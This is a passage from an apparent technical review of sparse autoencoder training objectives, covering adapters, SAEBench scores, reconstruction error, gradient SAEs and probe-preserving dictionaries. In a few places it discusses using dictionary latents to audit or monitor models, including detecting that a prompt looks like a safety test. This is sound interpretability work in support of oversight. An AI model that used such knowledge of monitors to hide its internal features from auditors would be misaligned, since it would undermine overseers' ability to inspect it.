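Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the dictionary unchanged and adjusted the network around it. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-2 addition has 4,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. They trained only these additions, called adapters, to bring the network's predictions with the dictionary inserted closer to those of the original network.

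One test used Gemma Scope, a set of JumpReLU dictionaries that Google had published for its Gemma 2 models. Training adapters in the layers after the dictionary on 15 million tokens reduced the cross-entropy increase by 30–55%. Predictions improved on average, but in one analysis they became worse on 37% of tokens.

Chen and colleagues also trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents, some on squared error and some on KL alone. On Gemma-2-2B, the KL-only dictionary took 243 hours to reach a cross-entropy of 2.57, while a squared-error dictionary with adapters took 12 hours. On Llama-3.2-1B, the adapter method was 2 to 10 times as fast as KL-only training, but the KL-only dictionary eventually reached a lower cross-entropy. The KL-only dictionaries may not have converged, even after more than a week of training.

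On GPT-2 small, shrinkage from the L1 penalty might have explained part of KL training's advantage. These Gemma-2-2B runs used TopK, which has no L1 penalty, and the KL-only dictionary still reached 2.57, while the ordinary one reached 2.60 but never 2.59. Some of the advantage therefore does not depend on that penalty.

Adapters change the network being studied, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be unacceptable for some purposes. They reply that inserting a dictionary already alters the network, and that adapters bring its predictions back toward the original. They also found that adapters moved activations in the layers after the dictionary slightly closer to their original values, so adapters don't seem to make the network's computation less like the original.

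This is a reasonable defense of the combined system as an imitation of the original, but causal claims based on the combined system can still be wrong about the original. Suppose the original network represents that a prompt looks like a safety test but never uses this information. An adapter could learn to read the information if it helps compensate for the dictionary's errors. Changing the latent that represents it would then change the adapted network's output, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that the original network uses the information too.

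Adapters placed only after the dictionary don't change its latents, so the dictionary neither loses nor gains quiet features. Adapters placed before it also change the activations it receives. Chen and colleagues used such adapters only with TopK dictionaries, because they could change how many latents are active in a JumpReLU dictionary.

Adapters may be most useful for tracing a computation through several layers, which requires inserting several dictionaries at once. With seven dictionaries inserted into Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy was 7.83, and adapters lowered it to 2.78.

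### Signs of one shared error

Karvonen tried several other methods on a TopK dictionary with 80 active latents. One applied a small linear correction to the reconstruction, and another used a small neural network. Neither changed the dictionary, but each achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning it. Adding either correction to a dictionary that had already been fine-tuned helped little.

If fine-tuning and a linear correction fixed separate errors, their gains should roughly add up. Suppose the cross-entropy increase is 0.10, and fine-tuning alone removes 0.040 of it while the linear correction alone removes 0.024. Applying both would leave 0.036 if they fixed separate errors, or about 0.060 if they fixed the same one. Karvonen's results resemble what we would expect if they fixed the same error.

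The error also seems to be simple, since a rank-2 LoRA adapter on the dictionary's own weights achieved more than half the gain of full fine-tuning. A rank-2 change to the decoder can shift reconstructions only within a two-dimensional plane, and a rank-2 change to the encoder can depend on only two additional combinations of the activation's entries. Chen and colleagues similarly found that adapters in only the next layer of the network achieved 88% of the gain from adapters in all later layers.

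Karvonen does not identify the error. It can't be shrinkage from an L1 penalty, because TopK dictionaries don't use one. The earlier theory suggests that squared error may give too little weight to a few directions to which the predictions are very sensitive. If so, a small correction along those directions would recover much of the loss. Measuring how sensitive the predictions are to the two directions that the rank-2 adapter writes to would test this.

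In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that takes its input, for each token, from the layer whose activation most influences the prediction. They then froze the encoder and fine-tuned the decoder on squared error plus KL divergence. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, although the same latents fired on the same tokens as before. These figures are probably totals over 512-token passages, which would make them about 0.97 and 0.19 per token. The dictionary started with an unusually high KL divergence and ended only slightly below the 109 of an ordinary TopK dictionary, so the size of the fall is weak evidence of how much ordinary dictionaries would gain.

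The experiment is also an extreme case of the gap between cross-entropy and KL described earlier. Before fine-tuning, inserting the dictionary lowered cross-entropy by 0.20, even though it changed the network's predictions a great deal. Karvonen's main comparisons use cross-entropy, so they could miss such changes.

These results support Karvonen's view that training on squared error had already found most of the features needed for ordinary predictions. When adapters sit only after a residual-stream dictionary, the later layers get information about the passage only from the reconstructions. The 30–55% improvement that Chen and colleagues measured must therefore come from better use of information the dictionary already preserved. The final stage of 25 million tokens is also too short to learn many rare features, since a latent that fires on one token in a million would fire only about 25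 times.

The case is weaker for the half to four-fifths of the cross-entropy increase that remained after Karvonen's final stage, some of which may come from features the dictionary lacks. The result with 20 active latents also suggests that a short correction is not enough when very few latents can be active. Because these measurements are all averages over ordinary text, they give almost no information about rare features and none about unread features.

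### What the concept tests measure

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests dictionaries on more than how well they reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Six of its eight measures concern particular concepts or bodies of knowledge.

| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Picks the one or few latents that best separate texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a classifier on them | The classifier is accurate |
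| Absorption | Checks whether the main latent for a first letter, such as S, stays off on some words with that letter while other latents fill in | This rarely happens |
| RAVEL | Copies selected latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and lets the model continue the text | The model places Paris in Japan but still says that people there speak French |
| Spurious-correlation removal | Trains a classifier for profession on data where profession and gender go together, then sets the latents for gender to zero | The classifier relies less on gender and judges profession better |
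| Targeted perturbation | Trains a classifier for each of several classes, then sets the latents for one class to zero | Only that class's classifier gets worse |
| Unlearning | Finds latents that fire on biology text but rarely on other text, and holds them at negative values whenever they fire | The model does worse on questions about hazardous biology and no worse on other subjects |

Sparse probing, spurious-correlation removal and targeted perturbation need only the activations and the dictionary, so they could in principle reveal that a dictionary has lost information the model doesn't use. But the concepts they test include sentiment, language and profession, which a language model probably uses to predict text. RAVEL and unlearning depend on the model's answers, so a feature the model doesn't use can't affect their scores.

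Karvonen and colleagues found that how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions poorly predicts these scores. Matryoshka dictionaries, which learn general and specific latents together in nested groups, preserved predictions slightly less well than TopK dictionaries but had the best scores on five of the eight measures. *SynthSAEBench* similarly found that, on synthetic data with known features, Matryoshka dictionaries matched those features best despite poor reconstruction, while the dictionaries with the best reconstruction matched them poorly.

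### Mixed scores after training on the output

Karvonen fine-tuned existing ReLU and TopK dictionaries for 15 million tokens and ran the tests before and after. The table also compares full end-to-end training with training on squared error alone, using the dictionaries from the 500-million-token experiment. A dash means Karvonen reports no clear change.

| Test | ReLU after fine-tuning | TopK after fine-tuning | Full end-to-end training compared with squared error |
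|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Better | — | — |
| RAVEL | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Spurious-correlation removal | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Targeted perturbation | Worse | Better | Worse |
| Absorption | — | — | Worse |
| Unlearning | — | Worse | — |

The changes were larger for ReLU than for TopK. Karvonen suggests that ReLU dictionaries had more room to improve because they started with worse reconstructions and suffered from shrinkage. This could explain the gains in sparse probing and RAVEL, but not the drops in the other two scores.

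Fine-tuning also had inconsistent effects on TopK dictionaries. It improved scores for spurious-correlation removal and targeted perturbation in the existing dictionaries, but modestly lowered both scores in those Karvonen trained from scratch.

These two tests are also the least reliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the benchmark by repeating tests on the same dictionary, following dictionaries through training, and checking scores against known features. With 500 latents removed at a time, both scores fell during training, which would rank an untrained dictionary above a trained one. On synthetic data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on spurious-correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of ten latents. At that setting, targeted perturbation scores barely correlated with how well the latents matched the true features.

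The audit also estimated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

| Test | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.035 |
| Spurious-correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.031 |
| Spurious-correlation removal, 500 latents | 0.086 |
| Targeted perturbation, 50 latents | 0.083 |
| Targeted perturbation, 500 latents | 0.039 |

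Chen and colleagues had reported that adapters improved three of these tests. One-latent probing accuracy rose from 0.732 to 0.760, the best score for spurious-correlation removal from 0.448 to 0.526, and the best score for targeted perturbation from 0.372 to 0.412. The probing gain is below the threshold, and the other two are below or barely above the thresholds for 500 latents. These gains are therefore weak evidence, although the thresholds are only a rough guide because they come from a different dictionary.

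The evidence against full end-to-end training therefore rests mainly on RAVEL and absorption. RAVEL's combined score is highly repeatable, but the audit could not check it against known features. The audit did not cover absorption. Repeatable scores on one dictionary also don't show how much the result would vary if Karvonen retrained each dictionary from a different random seed.

A newer version of sparse probing would be a better test. It uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and was the most reliable measure in the audit. Running it on several pairs of dictionaries, each pair trained from the same random seed but on different objectives, would show whether training on the model's output makes concepts harder to find.

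### Why full end-to-end training might score lower

Karvonen suspects that unshuffled data may be responsible. KL training can't shuffle activations across passages, and Karvonen used one passage of 1,024 tokens per batch. Each update therefore came from closely related tokens, which might distort the latents.

Two details count against this explanation. The squared-error dictionaries in the same comparison were also trained on the same unshuffled text, in the same order. When Karvonen fine-tuned TopK dictionaries with 32 passages per batch instead of 2, the scores hardly changed. That test covered only a short final stage, so unshuffled data could still do more harm over a full run on the combined loss. Repeating the full run with larger batches, as Karvonen proposes, would show whether it does.

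Another possibility is that the two kinds of training found different features that preserve predictions equally well. Similar cross-entropy doesn't guarantee similar latents. Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained dictionaries with ones whose decoder directions could move only slightly from their random starting points. The restricted dictionaries preserved predictions as well as fully trained ReLU dictionaries, and sometimes better. Karvonen did not directly compare the latents of the two kinds of dictionary, so it is unclear how much their features differ or whether one set is closer to what the network uses.

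The main difference between the dictionaries is more likely to be how they divide up information the network uses than whether they keep features it doesn't read. The combined loss penalizes dropping strong unread features. Full end-to-end training also did worse on RAVEL, and losing unread features can't lower a RAVEL score.

Karvonen also raises the possibility that the tests favor neatly separated concepts. For example, a network might store a city's country and language together, and a dictionary that did the same would be faithful to the network but score badly on RAVEL. In that case, a low score would not show that the dictionary misdescribes the computation.

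This defense applies more to explaining how the network makes a prediction than to auditing it. An auditor looking for requests about nerve agents needs latents that separate those requests from ordinary chemistry. If the network mixes the two, a dictionary that faithfully reproduces the mixture is a poor search tool.

### Gemma Scope 2

In December 2025, Google released dictionaries for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe training them on squared error and then fine-tuning "a select few" on the model's output. The loss for this stage generalizes Karvonen's:

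$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\mathrm{KL}}{1+\beta}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is as before, and $\beta$ sets the relative weight of the KL term. $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary training, and $\beta = 1$ gives Karvonen's loss. With $\beta = 3$, a 1% reduction in KL lowers the loss as much as a 3% reduction in squared error, so training does less to preserve features that later layers don't read.

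The paper's overview of the release does not identify which dictionaries went through this stage, and the paper's evaluation gives no separate results for them. The release therefore adds no evidence about which features the method keeps or loses, though it does show that a major laboratory found the method practical enough to use.

The general evaluation does illustrate the mismatch between squared error and behavior. Residual-stream dictionaries left about the same share of the variance unexplained as dictionaries for the outputs of attention and MLP layers, but inserting the residual-stream dictionaries raised cross-entropy more. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality.

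Reconstruction still guides practical choices. *Qwen-Scope*, a 2026 release for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses TopK dictionaries with 100 active latents. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) used these dictionaries alongside Gemma Scope 2 to study medical advice. Reconstruction error determined which Qwen layer it examined. The error at that layer was about 34%, compared with about 14% for the Gemma dictionaries.

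For features that are inactive on ordinary web text, Gemma Scope 2's choice of training data may matter more than its fine-tuning on KL. McDougall and colleagues adapted the dictionaries for chat models by training them further on real user prompts and the models' own responses. Chen and colleagues cite Kissane and colleagues, who found a latent for refusing requests in dictionaries trained on chat data but not in those trained on general text.

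## Interventions: how errors and feature directions change the output

To measure how a particular direction affects the network's output, a researcher can replace the activation $a$ with $a + \alpha d$, where $d$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is a distance, and compute the KL divergence between the original and changed output distributions. Neither reconstruction error nor a concept score measures this effect. The direction may come from a latent, from the reconstruction error or from random noise.

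Reading the passages on which a latent fires shows what it responds to, but not whether later layers use it. Reading passages alone could not have shown that later layers barely use the layer 10 direction in GPT-2, or that some well-matched latents in Bal's toy model have no effect on the output.

Adding a direction tests whether later layers can respond to it, while removing it tests whether they depend on it in that text. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) cites a finding by Lindsey that removing a latent harms a model much more than doubling its activation value. Both changes move the activation the same distance along the same line, so the small-error formula for KL predicts equal effects. The difference shows that removing a latent is often too large a change for that formula.

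The length of a push also matters, because a short push can make a direction look unused by later layers when a longer one would change the output. Giglemiani and colleagues moved activations near the start of GPT-2 small toward other points and measured the change at the last layer. Around real activations they found a plateau, where small pushes changed little, followed by a sharp rise. The rise was steepest after a push of length about 21 toward another real activation and about 26 toward a random point with matching statistics. Activations assembled from SAE latents had weaker plateaus, even when the latents' frequencies and similarities matched those in real activations.

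### How well squared error predicts behavior

When Gao and colleagues held L0 fixed and varied only the number of latents, squared error had a clean power-law relationship with both KL divergence and the increase in cross-entropy. Olmo and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they added random vectors to activations, a vector's length correlated only weakly with the resulting change in loss.

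Both results can be true because Gao and colleagues compared averages for whole dictionaries, while Olmo and colleagues compared individual errors. Suppose the KL divergence on each token is the squared error times a sensitivity that ranges from 0.001 to 1. Within one dictionary, the token with the largest squared error may have a tiny KL divergence. But if a larger dictionary halves the squared error on every token, the average KL divergence also halves. Dictionaries that differ only in size probably make errors with a similar mix of sensitive and insensitive directions.

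The two papers also used different measures of behavior. Olmo and colleagues measured the change in cross-entropy, which for a small error is the dot product of the error with a gradient. If errors pointed in random directions, about 8% would have less than a tenth of the typical effect by chance. KL divergence combines squared effects on all possible next tokens, so these chance cancellations matter less. An error's length should therefore predict KL better than it predicts the loss on one token. Olmo and colleagues predicted the loss better when they used the gradient to account for direction, especially for small errors and late layers.

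The power law doesn't carry over to dictionaries trained in other ways. Gao and colleagues found that TopK dictionaries raised cross-entropy less than dictionaries with other activation functions at the same squared error. When the researchers let more latents fire after training than during it, squared error eventually became much worse, while cross-entropy was less affected. Braun and colleagues' KL-only dictionaries are a more extreme case, since they preserved predictions well despite very large squared errors. Squared error is a reasonable guide to choosing a dictionary's size within one training recipe, but it is a poor way to compare training objectives.

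### What the reconstruction leaves out

Researchers who trace circuits, the paths through which features produce an output, often keep the reconstruction error as a separate node so that the network's behavior doesn't change. Marks and colleagues did this in their 2024 work on sparse feature circuits, as did Anthropic in its 2025 circuit tracing, which replaces MLP layers with transcoders. A circuit can show that an error node affects the output, but not what the node represents. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* argues that such black boxes undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

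*What is the functional role of SAE errors?* traces a circuit in Gemma-2-2B that makes a verb agree with its subject across a relative clause, as in "the keys that the man holds are". The paper reports that removing the residual-stream error nodes completely destroyed the model's performance. The errors may have contained grammatical information that the model needed, but removing them also changes the length of each activation, and normalization then changes everything that later layers receive. Replacing each error with one of equal length from an unrelated sentence would help separate these two explanations.

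In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the error in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a matrix to predict the error vector from the original activation, and called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. If a dictionary always omits the feature along $d$, the missing vector is $(d \cdot a)\,d$, which is a linear function of the activation. If it omits that feature only when some other latent fires, a matrix can't fully predict the error.

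On new tokens, the matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. The predicted errors pointed in quite different directions from the activations, so they weren't just shrinkage. Larger dictionaries also performed poorly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which may help explain why Gao and colleagues' averages were so regular.

| | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
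|---|---|---|
| Change as the dictionary grows at fixed L0 | Shrinks | Roughly constant in middle layers |
| Variance left unexplained by a new SAE trained on it | 54% | 59% |
| Interpretability of the new SAE's latents | About 5 percentage points higher | Lower |
| Contribution to the cross-entropy increase | In proportion to its size, or slightly more | In proportion to its size |

Engels and colleagues infer that linear error contains more features that a larger dictionary could still learn than nonlinear error does. Nonlinear error seems harder to remove. A slower, more accurate way of choosing activation values for a fixed dictionary cut the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part.

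The last row of the table matters most for choosing an objective. The test added one part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part helped roughly in proportion to its size, so neither consists mainly of directions the model doesn't use. Either part could still contain some of these directions, because the test restored all the directions in a part together.

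Engels and colleagues predicted the error from the original activation, so adding back the linear part of that error can restore information that the dictionary lost. Karvonen's linear correction could not restore this information because it was computed from the reconstruction.

### Reconstruction errors and random noise

In 2024, Gurnee reported that replacing a residual-stream activation in GPT-2 small with its reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence, as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. The gap remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation, so errors accumulating across a passage do not fully explain it.

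Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced much of this gap to the choice of random points. Gurnee's noise was isotropic, meaning it was equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the network is more sensitive to changes that follow this pattern. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the noise direction. At layer 6, this noise changed the predictions about as much as the reconstruction error did, although the match varied considerably between layers.

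They also corrected an earlier baseline by Heimersheim and Mendel, which moved each activation toward a random one. Moving an activation this way subtracts part of the original, which has a larger effect than adding something unrelated.

In the revised result, a reconstruction-trained dictionary's errors still affect the model's output, about as much as typical activation changes of the same length. One might expect this, because the reconstruction objective doesn't distinguish directions that later layers use from those they don't.

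Lee and Heimersheim got a different result when they moved activations along the error directions of the dictionaries that Braun and colleagues trained to preserve model behavior. KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50, as expected from KL training, and then rose steeply. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

The steep rise may come mostly from the KL-only reconstructions being too short. At layer 6, they have on average 31% of the original activation's length. If a reconstruction of this length pointed in exactly the right direction, its error would be $-0.69a$, where $a$ is the original activation, and moving further in the error's direction would shrink the activation to zero and then reverse it. These error directions therefore subtract the original activation, as the earlier baseline did, so the rise is only weak evidence that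 KL-only dictionaries make an unusual kind of mistake.

### Why behavior-trained latents did not have stronger effects

Latents from behavior-trained dictionaries should affect the output more than latents from reconstruction-trained ones, because behavior-trained dictionaries don't need to represent features that later layers don't use. Lee and Heimersheim tested this at layer 6 by choosing latents that were inactive in a passage and adding their directions to the activations at increasing lengths. They compared dictionaries with about 30 active latents per token.

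Latents from the KL-only dictionary had the smallest average effect. For short pushes at later layers, latents from the reconstruction-trained dictionary had larger effects than those from the hybrid with squared error, but this gap narrowed as the pushes grew longer. All three kinds of latents had larger effects than isotropic noise.

Comparing the dictionaries at equal L0 probably favors ordinary training. Within each kind of dictionary, latents had stronger effects when L0 was lower. Ordinary dictionaries need more active latents to preserve predictions equally well, so a comparison at equal performance would use an ordinary dictionary with a higher L0, whose latents should have weaker effects. That would narrow the gap between the two kinds and might reverse it.

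Lee and Heimersheim suggest that KL-only latents are weaker because their directions are more isotropic, meaning spread more evenly through the space. The evidence for isotropy is that KL-only latents are less similar to their nearest neighbors than ordinary latents are. Olmo and colleagues restate the suggestion as a claim that behavior-trained dictionaries exploit regions outside the usual activations, which goes further than Lee and Heimersheim do.

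Measurements by Olmo and colleagues allow a partial test. They trained TopK dictionaries at layer 7 of GPT-2 small, sorted the latents into three bands by similarity to their nearest neighbor, and sampled 30 from each band. The table shows the average rate at which the loss changes as an activation moves along a latent's direction.

| Similarity to the nearest latent | Trained on squared error (× 10⁻⁵) | Trained on KL (× 10⁻⁵) |
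|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.19 | 2.22 |
| Middle | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| High | 2.37 | 3.43 |

Within each dictionary, the most isolated latents have the smallest effects, as the isotropy explanation predicts. But when the dictionaries are compared, the KL-trained latents have effects at least as large in every band. They could still be weaker on average if most of them fell in the lowest band, but the table doesn't show how many do. Some of the most isolated latents are probably dead, which makes that row harder to interpret. The data therefore support a link between isolation and weak effects, but they don't show that this link explains the difference between objectives. The test is also indirect, because it measures the effects of tiny perturbations in different dictionaries.

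Another possible explanation is that KL training leaves arbitrary the part of a latent's direction that later layers don't read. Suppose a unit-length direction has a read part of length 0.6 and an unread part of length 0.8. A push of 10 along it then moves the activation only 6 units along directions that later layers use. If the push is small enough for the quadratic approximation to hold, its KL divergence is 36% of what the same push along a fully read direction of equal sensitivity would cause. In normal use, the encoder could compensate with a larger activation value.

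If the parts of the latents that don't affect the output are arbitrary, they would also make the latents more isotropic, so the two explanations overlap. Measuring each latent's effect at its usual activation value, rather than at a fixed length, would show whether KL-only latents are weak in practice.

### Gradient SAEs

Olmo and colleagues propose a dictionary that uses information about the output when it selects latents, but still trains on squared error. They call it a gradient SAE, or g-SAE. On each token, it works as follows:

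1. The encoder computes a raw activation value $z_i$ for each latent, as in a TopK dictionary.
2. The rest of the network runs to the end, and a backward pass gives the gradient $g$ of the prediction loss with respect to the activation.
3. The dot product $d_i \cdot g$ estimates how much the loss changes per unit of latent $i$'s direction.
4. Each latent receives the score $z_i\,(1 + \beta\,|d_i \cdot g|)$, with $\beta = 100{,}000$ in their experiments.
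5. The $k$ latents with the highest scores keep their original values $z_i$, and the decoder uses them to reconstruct the activation.

Suppose one latent has a raw value of 4 and a sensitivity of 0.00001, while another has a raw value of 2 and a sensitivity of 0.00005. Ordinary TopK ranks the first higher, but the g-SAE ranks the second higher because their g-SAE scores are $4 \times 2 = 8$ and $2 \times 6 = 12$. The reconstruction loss updates only the selected latents, so the selection rule also affects which directions the dictionary learns.

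This places g-SAEs between the two objectives. The loss rewards an accurate copy of the activation, including its unread parts, but the selection rule favors latents that affect the output. An unread latent has a sensitivity of zero, so its score is just its raw value. A latent with a sensitivity of 0.00002, typical of the table above, scores three times its raw value, so an unread latent would need to be three times as active to compete with it. Strong unread features could therefore survive when many latents can be active, but would be at a disadvantage when few can.

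The g-SAEs reconstructed activations about as well as TopK dictionaries and raised the model's loss slightly less. Fewer of their latents were dead, by a loose standard that counts a latent as dead if it doesn't fire for five consecutive batches.

| Active latents per token | g-SAE | TopK on squared error | TopK on KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 88% | 92% | 87% |
| 10 | 71% | 81% | 68% |
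| 32 | 34% | 43% | 29% |
| 64 | 19% | 26% | 16% |

Dictionaries trained on KL had the fewest dead latents at every setting except the sparsest, where they tied with g-SAEs. The order was reversed in Braun and colleagues' ReLU dictionaries at layer 6, where about 52% of KL-only latents and 44% of ordinary ones were dead. The number of dead latents therefore seems to depend on the encoder and training settings as well as the objective.

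g-SAEs showed their largest gain in steering. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues found the tokens that get the highest logits when the network's output matrix is applied directly to the latent's direction. They then added the direction to activations in arbitrary contexts and measured how much the probability of those tokens rose. On average, it rose more than five times as much for g-SAE latents as for TopK latents, with less increase for other tokens. Three human raters judged g-SAE and TopK latents about equally interpretable and KL-trained latents slightly less so.

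The strongest latents were similar in both dictionaries. The g-SAE had a higher average mainly because fewer of its latents failed to affect their associated tokens. Olmo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method did not produce artificially powerful directions, which seems reasonable. Some of the ineffective latents might still be worth keeping for an audit, though. A latent that activates on prompts that look like safety tests may not promote any particular word, so it would count as a failure here even if it detected those prompts accurately.

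Using gradients also has a practical drawback. The loss depends on the token that actually comes next, so later text can affect whether a latent fires. That text is available to an auditor reading a finished transcript but not to a monitor watching a model as it writes. Olmo and colleagues also note that the gradient may give little information about larger changes when an activation sits on a plateau.

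### Effects that depend on the context

Averages like those in the steering test rely on a latent having roughly the same effect wherever it fires. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this on three dictionaries trained to reconstruct activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B. They removed one active latent at a time from the reconstruction, recorded the change in every logit, and repeated this in up to 64 contexts per latent. If a latent had a consistent effect, its logit changes would point in about the same direction in every context.

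They first looked at latents that fired on at least 90% of examples in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or translating one. Many of these latents affected the output as a group. On a task that required matching trigger words to labels, removing nine latents from the TopK dictionary lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at about 94%. But of the 239 latents selected across tasks and dictionaries, only three had a single consistent direction of effect, and three more had effects confined to a few directions.

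A latent that helps with copying has the same function in different prompts but different effects on the output. Removing it should lower the logit for the word being copied, which might be "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another.

Latents tied to facts were somewhat more regular. Hoang and colleagues analyzed 10,632 latents involved in changing which country the model assigns to a city. About a fifth had structured effects involving a few directions, but only 25 had one consistent direction. Many of the others did not fit any category, and the categories depend on thresholds the researchers chose.

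Hoang and colleagues did not test behavior-trained dictionaries. KL training requires the complete reconstruction to preserve the output in each context, but it doesn't require any individual latent to have the same effect in every context, so there is little reason to expect it to make effects more consistent. When Menon and colleagues used a causal term that rewards more regular effects, they no longer found interpretable latents for counting or bracket matching. Hoang and colleagues' results suggest that requiring consistent effects in a language model could similarly penalize latents for copying and other context-dependent operations.

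A small average effect is weak evidence that the rest of the model doesn't use a latent. If the latent raises a logit in half the contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, the average change is zero, even though every prediction has changed. KL divergence avoids this cancellation because it is never negative, but it doesn't show whether the latent has similar effects in different contexts.

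### Certifying a dictionary as a stand-in

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask when a network with a dictionary inserted is close enough to the original to support a guarantee about the original's loss. They first run calibration text through the dictionary and collect every latent that appears among the 64 most active on any token. On new text, they then use a version of the network restricted to this pool. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, their bound is

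$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\eta .$$

$R(M)$ is the original network's average loss, and $R(h)$ is the average loss with the restricted dictionary inserted. $\epsilon$ is the average absolute change in loss caused by the unrestricted dictionary. $\eta$ is the fraction of test passages that need a latent outside the pool, and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss on one passage. The method smooths every prediction slightly to keep the loss finite. A certificate succeeds if the bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

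For Llama-3-8B, uniform guessing has a loss of 16.97 bits, and $\Delta$ is also about 16.97. At layer 30, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05, for a total of 7.17 bits, so the certificate succeeds with enough test passages. At layer 16 they add up to 17.05, so no amount of test data would be enough. The results improved greatly from early to late layers:

| Layer | Average absolute change in loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Same most likely token as the original |
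|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 12.05 | 0.8% |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 18% |
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.87 | 36% |
| 30 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 67% |

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that reconstructions at late layers were closer to the original even after only one or two further layers, and that later computation amplified their errors less. In GPT-2 small, the choice of layer made much less difference.

The failures at early layers may come from how the dictionaries were tested. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only the 64 highest values from each dictionary, whether or not it had been trained that way. Gao and colleagues showed that changing the number of active latents after training can make reconstruction much worse. Repeating the test with each dictionary's own activation rule would show how much this choice contributed to the failures.

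The test is also easy to pass. The layer 20 dictionary can pass even though the network's top prediction matches its original one on only 36% of tokens. The researchers present the certificate as a test of predictive behavior, not of whether individual latents are meaningful or have the right causal role. They also note that measuring the original network's loss directly gives a tighter bound on it.

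A dictionary can drop every unread feature without raising any term in the bound. Rare features affect the bound slightly, because a passage that needs a latent outside the pool counts toward $\eta$. If one passage in 10,000 needs such a latent, this adds less than 0.002 bits, however dangerous the passage is.

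## Training a dictionary to keep chosen information readable

A monitor for a language model can be as simple as a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of an activation's entries to estimate a label, such as whether a user is asking for medical advice. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples. If they apply the probe to a dictionary's reconstruction instead of the original activation, the label has to remain predictable from that reconstruction. This goal differs from copying activations, because researchers can fit new weights to entries that don't match the original ones, and from preserving the output, because later layers don't have to use the information.

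Some evidence suggests that training on KL divergence makes information harder to read. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested how well the best single latent could identify attributes of the user, such as marital status. KL-trained dictionaries did worse on this test as the training data grew, and they gained less than ordinary dictionaries from having 50 active latents instead of 16. However, a dictionary can fail this test even if it represents an attribute, because it may spread the attribute over several latents. The model also acts on the attributes tested, so the result doesn't cover features the model doesn't use.

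### Measuring what a refitted probe can read

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) adds readability to the training loss. The "decoder" in the title is the probe, not the part of the SAE that produces the reconstruction.

The method takes a group of $n$ tokens and stacks their activations as the rows of a matrix $X$. A target $y$ assigns one number to each token, such as 1 for medical text and 0 for everything else. Ridge regression then finds the probe weights $w$ that minimize

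$$\tfrac{1}{n}\lVert Xw - y\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalizes large weights, so the probe relies less on faint directions, which need large weights to have any effect. The probe's predictions are

$$K_X\, y, \qquad K_X = X\left(X^\top X + n\lambda I\right)^{-1}X^\top .$$

The matrix $K_X$ doesn't depend on $y$, so the same matrix gives the best probe's predictions, $K_X y$, for every target. Fitting a separate probe to the reconstructions $\hat X$ gives $K_{\hat X}$. The distortion for a target $y$ is $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat X}\, y\rVert^2$, the squared difference between the two probes' predictions.

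The training loss adds up this distortion over a sample of targets $y_j$ and combines it with squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\frac{\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2} + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_j \lVert K_X y_j - K_{\hat X}\, y_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert K_X y_j\rVert^2} + \text{sparsity term}.$$

If the targets are random, all readouts count equally. To protect particular information, a researcher adds targets that represent it.

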